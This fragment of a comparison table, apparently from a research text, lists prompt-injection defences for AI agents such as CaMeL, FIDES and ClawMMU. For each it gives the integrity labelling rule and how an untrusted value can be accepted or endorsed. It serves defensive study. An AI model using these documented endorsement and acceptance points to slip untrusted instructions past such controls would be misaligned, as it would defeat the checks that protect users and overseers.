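| CaMeL | Strict integrity for the planning model; low-water mark for each value | A policy or the user may accept an untrusted value |
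| FIDES | Strict integrity while text stays hidden; low-water mark once the planner inspects it | A policy may accept untrusted arguments or short answers |
| Prudentia | As for FIDES | The user may endorse a text before the planner reads it |
| Siddiqui and colleagues' permissive rule | The audit version of the low-water mark, since it labels answers but blocks nothing | Inputs that the answer didn't need no longer count |
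| *SPA* | Low-water mark for each step | The code works out the labels before the plan runs |
| *Language-Based Agent Control* | Low-water mark | The label covers a running computation and includes secrecy |
| ClawMMU | Low-water mark for memories and values; ring policy for the model's decision to call a tool | The owner may raise a label or revoke a source |
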